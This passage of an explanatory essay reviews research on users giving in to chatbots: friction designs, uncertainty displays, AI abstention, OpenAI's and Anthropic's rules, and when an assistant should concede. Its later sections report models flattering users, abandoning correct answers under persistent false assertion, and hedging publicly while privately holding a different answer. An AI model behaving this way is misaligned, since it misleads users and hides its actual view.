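| Useful corrections, when the chatbot was right (120 disputes) | 75 | 60 |
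| Correct final answers (200 disputes) | 125 | 120 |

The softer style prevents 10 harmful switches but also 15 useful corrections, so the share of correct final answers falls from 62.5 to 60 per cent. Counting only harmful switches would show a reduction of a third.

With the softer style, users are 12.5 percentage points less likely to switch, whether the chatbot is right or wrong. The style makes them harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad. This improves accuracy only if users are right in more than half of the disputes. If users had been right in 120 disputes and the chatbot in 80, it would have prevented 15 harmful switches and 10 useful corrections.

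The result also depends on how many people gave in without being convinced. Suppose all 10 harmful switches were sincere, but five of the 15 lost corrections would have come from users who typed the chatbot's answer without believing it. With the softer style, the same number of people would then privately hold the right answer, although five fewer would state it.

### Making people think before they see the advice

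"Cognitive forcing" is a form of design friction that makes people think for themselves when deciding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong about three of every 12 meals. In the simple designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion and explanation appeared. The table shows how well participants chose which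 ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped when the AI was wrong, though people who used them still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The steps made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging by the averages in the table, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on the nine meals where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out the larger gain on the three where it was wrong.

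Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). On average, they didn't like the forcing designs significantly less, but people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. The benefits also varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it, the share who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, despite a wrong suggestion, rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant.

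Only one of the three forcing designs recorded a first answer, so the fall from 64 to 48 per cent does not measure a fall in harmful switches.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer before seeing any advice, so their experiment shows what other changes add to that step. Participants tried two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be right or wrong, and answered again. They could earn a bonus for correct answers both times. One group saw the advice unaltered. The others saw it with a warning about relying on it, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that guided them toward an answer without stating it.

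These changes made people rely less on wrong advice but generally less on correct advice too, as the softer style does in the hypothetical example. Only the warning helped people judge when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions. Leaving the answer unstated made people better at relying on themselves in both tasks, but they took significantly longer to work through the advice. In some cases, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after making the right choice.

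Forcing steps do not always work, even against wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *AI Watchdog* also found no test of cognitive forcing against manipulative design in longer chatbot conversations. So nobody yet knows whether writing down "1932" before the chat would help the bridge user hold out through three rounds of argument, as writing down their answers helped Deutsch and Gerard's students hold out against a group.

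### Expressing uncertainty

A chatbot that expresses doubt gives users a reason to trust their own answer and may make contradicting it less awkward. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

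Villavicencio and colleagues tested visual signs of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, with darker shading for greater uncertainty.

The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The two kinds of score did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer source links, so they relied more on the AI's account of where it might be wrong. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The results do not show how many people gave up a correct answer, or how many useful corrections participants missed.

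Users may have misread the shading, which shows how likely the model was to choose a word, not how likely a statement is to be true. Bo and colleagues warn about this confusion, and in their experiment, highlighting uncertain words affected reliance least and worsened people's opinion of the advice. If a model gives "opened" and "was completed" similar probabilities, the interface might shade the verb in a sentence about the bridge but leave a wrong date unshaded, which could make the date look correct.

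Showing a single confidence figure for each suggestion did not clearly help either. One of the simple designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and people did no better than with the explanation alone.

### An AI that stays silent on some questions

An AI can also avoid a dispute by giving no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied whether people treat an AI's advice differently when it sometimes gives none. They analysed eight personal finance decisions from each of 455 online participants. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and then confirmed or changed their choice. They never learned which options were good.

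The researchers told one group that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise only when it judged its input to be useful. In fact, the second group got no advice on two randomly chosen decisions between the third and the sixth, and saw only "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. Whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

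Silence had different effects depending on how skilled people thought they were. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3 per cent accepted the later advice if the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2 per cent if it had always advised. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1 per cent with silence and 73.4 per cent without it. That second difference was not significant, but the effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups. Participants' actual accuracy on earlier decisions did not predict how they responded to silence, so the effect seems to have depended on their self-rated skill rather than their accuracy.

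Silence seems to have kept self-rated experts receptive to advice rather than made them more receptive. When their first choice was poor, experts in the two groups initially accepted advice about equally often (60.6 per cent in the group that later encountered silence and 56.7 per cent in the group that always got advice). Later, acceptance was 67.2 per cent in the first group but had dropped to 41.4 per cent in the second.

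Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental burden of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment. Self-rated experts reported less burden when the AI was sometimes silent (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), while the others reported the same burden either way. But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point gap. They also measured burden after the decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect how people had already responded to the advice.

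The burden here worked against the AI, unlike the effort of disagreeing, which pushes users to give in. The form already showed each participant's first choice when it asked for a final one, so a tired person could simply keep it. In a chat that continues until someone concedes, a tired user could end up agreeing with the AI.

#### Was it reactance?

The always-advised group faced more disagreement from the AI before the last two decisions, about three instances on average compared with one. Repeated contradiction might have irritated the self-rated experts and made them resist later advice. The researchers tested this explanation in three ways:

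- They checked whether experts who had met more disagreement in the always-advised group accepted less advice at the end. There was no such link.
- They compared how far acceptance had dropped. It fell from 56.7 to 38.2 per cent among experts who had met three or fewer disagreements, and only to 45.8 per cent among those who had met more. Reactance should have produced the opposite pattern.
- They compared two statistical models of the experts' decline. The stage of the experiment helped to explain it, but the number of disagreements did not.

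These tests are evidence against reactance but don't rule it out. The always-advised group included only 55 self-rated experts, and the number of disagreements was only partly random. The AI also disagreed whenever someone's first choice was poor, so people who faced more disagreement had often made more mistakes. They may have been less sure of themselves and so more willing to accept advice, which could hide any irritation.

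The AI recommended only good options, so the experiment could not produce harmful switches, but it did show lost corrections. On the four decisions where the AI could withhold advice, 83 per cent of final choices were good, compared with 91 per cent in the group that always got advice, even though both groups' first choices were about equally good. On the last two decisions, the figures were 86 and 87 per cent. Self-rated experts gained some accuracy relative to the others at that stage, but participants as a whole did not make up for the accuracy lost when advice was withheld. A real system would lose fewer corrections if it withheld advice mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

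### Adding friction to a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six chatbots that made each exchange slower or more demanding. Twenty-four people used all six, along with an ordinary chatbot, to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They also wrote one paragraph without AI. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The average rating was 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.71 without AI.

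| Design | What it did | Rise in ownership over the ordinary chatbot | How some users responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 2.25 | Developed their own argument, or grew frustrated if they already had one |
| Think Multiplier | Required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Padded prompts with repeated letters or pasted in the chatbot's earlier text |
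| Less is More | Gave one sentence per reply | 1.38 | Asked for a thesis, then claims, evidence and examples |
| Timer Lockout | Hid each reply again after 15 seconds | 1.21 | Asked for information one sentence at a time, or wrote the paragraph themselves |
| User Echo | Asked users to draft an answer before it replied | 1.04 | Stated their own position, then had the chatbot develop it |
| Hold Reveal | Showed the reply only while users held down four keys | 1.00 | Asked for shorter summaries or bullet points |

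All six designs increased workload, frustration and time. On average, people took longer with each design than when writing without AI. Think Multiplier added the most time, more than doubling the ordinary chatbot's average of 3.15 minutes. It also raised frustration the most, while User Echo raised it the least. One participant called writing 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off".

Memory improved most when people had to build the answer themselves. After a break, they recalled about 78 per cent of what they had written with Elenchus, compared with 38 per cent with the ordinary chatbot. User Echo was the only design that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this was because users gave their own view first but could then adopt the chatbot's finished prose. Asking for a first answer may therefore not keep people involved for the rest of a conversation.

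The topics had no correct answers, so the study could not measure harmful switches or lost corrections. A feeling of ownership is also weak evidence of independent judgment, since people can feel strongly that an opinion is theirs even if a chatbot persuaded them of it. The workarounds are another limit, because padding a prompt with letters takes effort without making anyone think.

### Gentler wording

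*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compared three ways for a chatbot to tell people that they were making a poor choice. The 158 US participants imagined that they had resolved to do something sensible, such as eating less salt after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and were now planning to do the opposite. In the direct style, the chatbot responded to the plan by telling them what they should and should not do. In the polite style, it suggested an alternative. In the third style, called "verbal leakage", it hesitated and let a criticism slip out before correcting itself.

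| Response to the chatbot | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Replies saying they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite style provoked the least reactance and was the most persuasive, but many people found it bland or forgettable. Some thought verbal leakage was funny and human, while others found it rude. The direct style made some people resist, and one said it made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This is the reverse of giving in, because the person privately agreed with the chatbot but wanted to act against its advice.

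These results suggest that when a chatbot's advice is good, blunt wording makes people more likely to reject useful corrections. The study did not test bad advice, and wording that makes people more receptive could also lead them to switch to a worse choice when the chatbot is wrong. Politeness may not always persuade, however. In Jones and colleagues' factual disputes, messages that validated the user's view before correcting it were associated with less switching. People in Cox and colleagues' study also only imagined their plans, so their answers may not predict what they would do.

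### Opposing and agreeing chatbots

A chatbot could also help people test their views by always arguing the other side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One chatbot opposed whatever the student said, one agreed with it, and one gave an argument for each side. After at least five rounds, 59 per cent of students in the opposing group had changed their stated position, compared with 33 per cent in the agreeing group and 31 per cent in the balanced group.

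Only the difference between the opposing and balanced groups was significant, although the paper's summary of its findings says the opposing chatbot also changed significantly more opinions than the agreeing one. A third of the students whose chatbot agreed with them still changed position, so much of the change in the opposing group may have had other causes. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change. Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, rating it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing chatbot and 5.49 for the balanced one. Three students called the opposing chatbot pushy or rigid, though others praised its reasoning.

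The students then discussed the same topic by text with someone secretly working for the researchers. This person disagreed at first and gradually moved toward consensus. Students who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 per cent of exchanges, compared with 31 per cent for those who had faced the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in both groups, at 12 and 14 per cent, so the opposing chatbot did not make students noticeably more combative. The statistical test treated all 502 exchanges as independent, although each student contributed about six, so the evidence for a carry-over effect is weaker than it would be with 502 independent exchanges.

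This second discussion ended only when both sides agreed, which gave students a reason to concede just to finish. All three groups had the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain the difference between them. But a student used to an agreeable chatbot may have been more sincerely open to the other person's points, or just quicker to say "I agree".

### Whether anyone gave in

None of these experiments measured giving in separately from conviction. Even those that recorded a first and a final answer did not report whether people believed the final one. The opinions in Song and colleagues' study are especially hard to interpret because students reported them to the same chatbot that had argued with them. A private measure taken before the students met the other person would have been a better guide to what they believed.

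Wolczynski and colleagues may already have some of the data needed to test whether occasional silence changes how often people accept advice they doubt. Their participants rated their confidence in their first choice and later in the AI's recommendation, both from 0 to 100. Someone who rated their own choice at 80 and the recommendation at 40, but switched anyway, would be a likely case of giving in. The researchers could count such switches, though the ratings would be only a rough guide because both options could be good.

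## When an assistant should hold its position, concede or stop arguing

Delays, warnings and first-answer boxes change the conditions of a disagreement, but the assistant still has to respond when it says the bridge opened in 1934 and a user replies "no, it was 1932". It can concede, restate its claim, or stop arguing while the two of them still disagree. If it stops arguing, it hasn't withdrawn its claim, though stopping may look like a polite way of conceding.

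| What the assistant does | What it might write | When this is honest | What keeping their answer costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes | "You're right, it was 1932." | Only if its evidence now favours 1932 | Nothing |
| Restates its claim | "It was 1934, because the steel arrived late." | Only if its evidence still favours 1934 | Another round of reading and replying |
| Ends the argument | "I still have 1934, but I may be wrong. Shall we go on with the article?" | Whenever it describes its own view correctly | Almost nothing |

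Conceding relieves the user of the burden of disagreeing, but if the assistant's evidence still favours 1934, the assistant is giving in without being convinced and telling the user something that is probably false. Ending the argument also removes nearly all of that burden, because the user no longer has to produce either a rebuttal or a "fine, you're right". The assistant's view stays on the screen, so a user who was wrong can come back to it.

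An assistant can state its position and then stop arguing, whereas interrogators may make questioning seem endless. OpenAI recommends stopping in at least one case in its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave. When a user insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has mentioned the scientific consensus, the recommended reply is "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!"

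The cost model predicts that such a reply would reduce giving in, but no experiment described so far has tested this. The assistant would then have to stop arguing, because adding one more argument after a closing line reopens the dispute. A dismissive line such as "believe what you like" could also make disagreeing more unpleasant than before.

Ending the argument also helps only people who can act on their own view, which a bank customer disputing a fee often cannot.

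### How likely the assistant is to be right

Whether an assistant should concede depends on how likely it is to be right once it knows that the user disagrees. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The assistant gets 90 per cent of such questions right, the user gets 80 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

- The assistant is right and the user is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
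- The user is right and the assistant is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Suppose an assistant answers 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 26 questions in 100, and the assistant will be right on 18 of those, or 69 per cent. If the user instead answers 95 per cent correctly, they will disagree on about 14 in 100, and the assistant will be right in only 32 per cent of those disputes. The assistant should therefore hold its position against the first user and tell the second that they are probably right.

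An assistant seldom knows how accurate its user is, though it may have clues, such as the user mentioning that they worked on the bridge. People probably object more often when they have good reason to, so a user who objects is likely to be more reliable on that question than on questions in general. Even against the first user, an assistant that always insisted would be wrong in about three disputes out of ten. "I think it was 1934, but I may be wrong" expresses its 0.69 probability of being right better than a flat assertion.

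If the first user just repeats "1932", the assistant's chance of being right should stay close to 69 per cent, because the second statement comes from the same memory as the first. If the user instead reads the date off a plaque, and such plaques are right 95 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 11 per cent, and the honest reply is "You're right, it was 1932". Likewise, a third fluent account of the construction delays from the assistant adds no evidence if it draws on the same source as the first two.

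The calculation changes if the errors are not independent. Suppose the user and the assistant sometimes rely on the same faulty website, so that both are wrong on five questions in 100 instead of two. Those shared mistakes never produce a dispute, and the assistant is right in 75 per cent of the remaining disputes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI tells its models to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question, and not to change their stance solely to agree with the user. It also rules out white lies by default. For example, if someone who has cheated on their partner asks whether she will ever forgive them, the model should not promise that she will.

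Under OpenAI's rules on persuasion, a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. When pointing out a possible mistake, it should be brief and respectful, and never "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". It should never aim to persuade, and once the user understands the concern, it should respect their decision. Users can still ask to be persuaded. If someone writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, it should make the case for taxes.

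*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, objected to the rule against trying to change anyone's mind, arguing that it is good to change people's minds by giving them information. OpenAI's flat-Earth example supports the objection. When the user says the horizon looks flat, the recommended reply explains that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. That gives the user a reason to change their mind, whatever the model intends. A rule that the model should give its reason and then let the user weigh it would be easier to follow than a rule about the model's intentions.

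Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closer to such a rule. It prohibits manipulation, meaning influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, but allows evidence and argument. Anthropic also asks Claude not to flatter people and to respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Anthropic wants Claude to state the answer plainly even if it is unwelcome.

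The companies differ more on honesty. Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule, which forbids even white lies. OpenAI treats it as a default that a business building on its models can explicitly override, although the company warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. OpenAI's instruction to avoid being persistent is weaker still, because it has the lowest level of authority and context alone can override it. It therefore offers little protection against a business that wants a stubborn support bot.

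Neither company specifies how many rounds a model should argue before it stops. OpenAI's condition, that the user understands the concern, is hard to check in a chat, because a user who is just tired may also write "fine, I get it." The user is plainly wrong in both of OpenAI's flat-Earth examples, so the examples don't show what a model should do when the user might be right. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment than on worked cases, so Claude has to decide when repeating an explanation has become pressure.

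These documents describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how well they do. The wording above dates from October 2025, and the rules have since been updated. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

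### What it costs to concede too easily

An assistant that wrongly concedes leaves the user with the original mistake and a new reason to believe it. Much of the concern is about personal advice, where the assistant often has only the user's version of events.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues. They gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose posts where most human readers thought the poster had been in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51 per cent of the time.

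The researchers then ran two kinds of experiment with more than 2,400 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict and either a sycophantic or a polite but critical AI response to it, then answered as if they were the person in the story. In the other, participants discussed their own conflicts with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. In both, people who got sycophantic advice were more convinced that they were right, less willing to apologize or change their behaviour, and more likely to say they would use the model again.

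The ratings do not show why the groups differed. Criticism may have convinced some people that they had behaved badly, while others may have offered to apologize because that was clearly expected. The study also compares only two kinds of AI advice, so it can't show whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this second point about Cheng's research on repairing conflicts in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their own experiment includes people who got no advice.

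Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic. If chatbots just encourage people's first inclinations, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart.

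With the ordinary chatbot, the gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that the gap would grow. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, and the result did not differ significantly from having no chat.

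People seem to have taken information from the chatbot while allowing for its bias. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and when opposing points made up a larger share of its arguments. On tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap did not narrow more in longer chats, so there is no sign that people moved because the conversation wore them down.

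Jones and colleagues found that people switched more often when a chatbot flattered them, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery or validation made critical information easier to accept. An assistant that has to disagree may therefore gain little by praising the user first.

The narrowing is harder to judge on questions of taste or morality, where no accuracy score can show why people's answers moved closer together. If two people started far apart on how much to give a stranger, each may have noticed something they had overlooked, or both may have drifted toward the chatbot's answer.

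Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic models, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found a similar average level and no upward trend over time.

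### Whether models concede at the right moments

Early tests found that some models changed their answers when told only that someone disagreed. In *Who Has the Final Say?*, Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between two applicants for a job as an airline pilot. When they told it that one partner preferred the other applicant, it reversed its choice in 40.2 per cent of trials. When eight partners all preferred the other applicant, it reversed its choice in all but one of 1,135 trials. The applicants had mixed strengths, so there was no correct answer, but the partners gave no reasons for their preferences. Arlinghaus and colleagues recommend asking a model for its assessment before telling it what anyone else thinks.

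OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and those figures are weak evidence about its successors. A newer test does use questions with correct answers. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while one or more hostile agents kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers also asked each non-hostile agent the question privately and kept its reply out of the discussion.

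In the version closest to an argument with a stubborn user, one agent faced a single opponent. Among agents that had given the right answer beforehand, 38.6 per cent gave the false one at the end. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, and the opponent was another AI, so the figure may not apply to people arguing with the strongest assistants. But it suggests that persistence without evidence still worked on some models in 2026. Knowing more facts did not protect the models. Two of them each knew 85 per cent of the answers, but one abandoned 25 per cent of those answers and the other abandoned 80 per cent.

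In groups of ten with three hostile agents, the other seven gave the false answer privately after 51.6 per cent of their turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7 per cent. People who give in show the opposite pattern, agreeing openly more often than they do privately. When agents still gave the true answer privately, they openly rejected the false one in only 61.9 per cent of their turns, and mostly hedged or ignored it in the rest. An assistant should therefore state its current view when it ends an argument, because a vague reply can come from a model that has kept its answer or from one that has changed it.

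A model that never changes its position would be no better than one that gives in too easily. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) studies whether models retreat from scientific consensus when users express doubt. The title implies a related worry, that a model may hold firm without good grounds.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal generated dialogues in which one model tried to talk another into a better or a worse answer, then trained models to prefer replies that led to correct answers, whether that meant yielding or holding out. Models trained only to resist became worse at accepting good corrections, and models trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Models trained on both did best when they faced a mix of good corrections and misleading arguments. The method depends on questions with known answers,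 so it helps less in disputes where nobody can supply one.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide some of the most useful evidence, because their models argued with people. The models conceded in 8.0 per cent of the conversations where they defended a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 where they defended a truth.

A user can learn a lot from such a concession but very little from its absence. Suppose an assistant defends truths and falsehoods equally often. If it concedes, the chance that it was defending a falsehood is over 99 per cent. If it holds out, the chance is still about 48 per cent. An assistant defending a falsehood will usually hold out, so a user should not take its firmness as a sign that it has good grounds.

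These rates come from an artificial situation in which models were ordered to defend a falsehood. An ordinary assistant has no such orders, which should make it readier to concede. But Jones and colleagues' models could probably often work out that the assigned answer was wrong, whereas an assistant defending its own mistake may have nothing in its training that points to the right answer. The rates don't measure how often assistants admit mistakes of that kind.

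A concession is informative only if the assistant concedes only when the evidence has changed. If an assistant conceded 40 per cent of disputes regardless of whether it was right, its "you're right" would carry no information. In the earlier example, the user who is right 80 per cent of the time would still have a 69 per cent chance of being wrong after the assistant conceded.

### Facts, value judgments and the user's own decisions

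OpenAI justifies restraint by arguing that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity. A user who types "fine, you're right" without meaning it hasn't weighed the evidence and reached a conclusion they can explain later or revise if new facts turn up. Restraint also matters because ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, so a habit of pressing one view would push many people the same way, even when that view is wrong.

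But a person can't reason well about facts they don't have. If a user plans to combine two drugs that interact dangerously, an assistant that keeps quiet to avoid an argument leaves them to decide based on a false belief. OpenAI considers a model to be lying by omission when it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on Cheng's study, told Scientific American that the friction of hearing from other people feels bad but that "we learn from it".

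Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes a position between the two, in which AI raises an important ethical consideration that someone has missed, without applying pressure. It reports that leading models did this less often than its author wanted.

The assistant can avoid most of the conflict by separating evidence from pressure. The first warning about the drugs gives the user something to reason with. A second may be worth giving in plainer words, or just before the user acts, because the harm could be severe and the user may have misread the first. By the fifth, the assistant is mainly making it harder to disagree. The user may then type "okay, I won't take them" and take them anyway, in which case the pressure hasn't protected the user and the assistant has lost its chance to suggest calling a pharmacist.

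How far an assistant should press its position also depends on whether the dispute is about facts or values. Evidence can settle when the bridge opened, so the assistant should state its answer and change it only for a reason. Whether the city should have spent the money on housing instead is a value judgment. On most moral questions, OpenAI wants its models to set out the considerations without taking a side, but to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The assistant can still correct a user who has the bridge's cost wrong, without judging whether the money was well spent.

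Some questions are the user's to decide even when the facts are clear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has been saving for a home asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. OpenAI recommends that the assistant bring up the savings goal before drafting anything. The example stops there, but if the user replies that they have thought about it, OpenAI's rule about respecting decisions implies that the assistant should write the letter. Asking for a justification each time would make it harder for users to act on decisions that are theirs, not the assistant's.

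Many disputes mix these kinds. When a user asks whether it is bad that they take fentanyl twice a week, the overdose risk is a fact, but what to do about it is largely their decision. OpenAI's recommended answer explains the risk and suggests where to find help, without condemning the user. Users have less right to decide when someone else would be harmed, as when a parent misreads the dose of a child's medicine. The assistant then has good reason to repeat the warning and decline to help with the wrong dose, but it still has no reason to demand that the parent say the assistant was right.

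### A way to end the dispute about the bridge

Suppose a user asks an assistant to proofread an article that gives 1932 as a bridge's opening date. The assistant corrects two typos and adds: "Your article says the bridge opened in 1932. A county history I found gives 1934 and explains that the steel arrived late. The plaque on the bridge or the council minutes should show which date is right."

The user writes back, "No, it was 1932." This adds no evidence, so the assistant has no reason to concede, and it has already given its own evidence. It replies: "I still think 1934 is more likely, but I'm relying on one book and you may know the bridge better than I do. I've left 1932 in your article. If you get a chance to look at the plaque, I'd use the date on it." The user asks for a shorter headline without responding to the point, and the assistant writes one.
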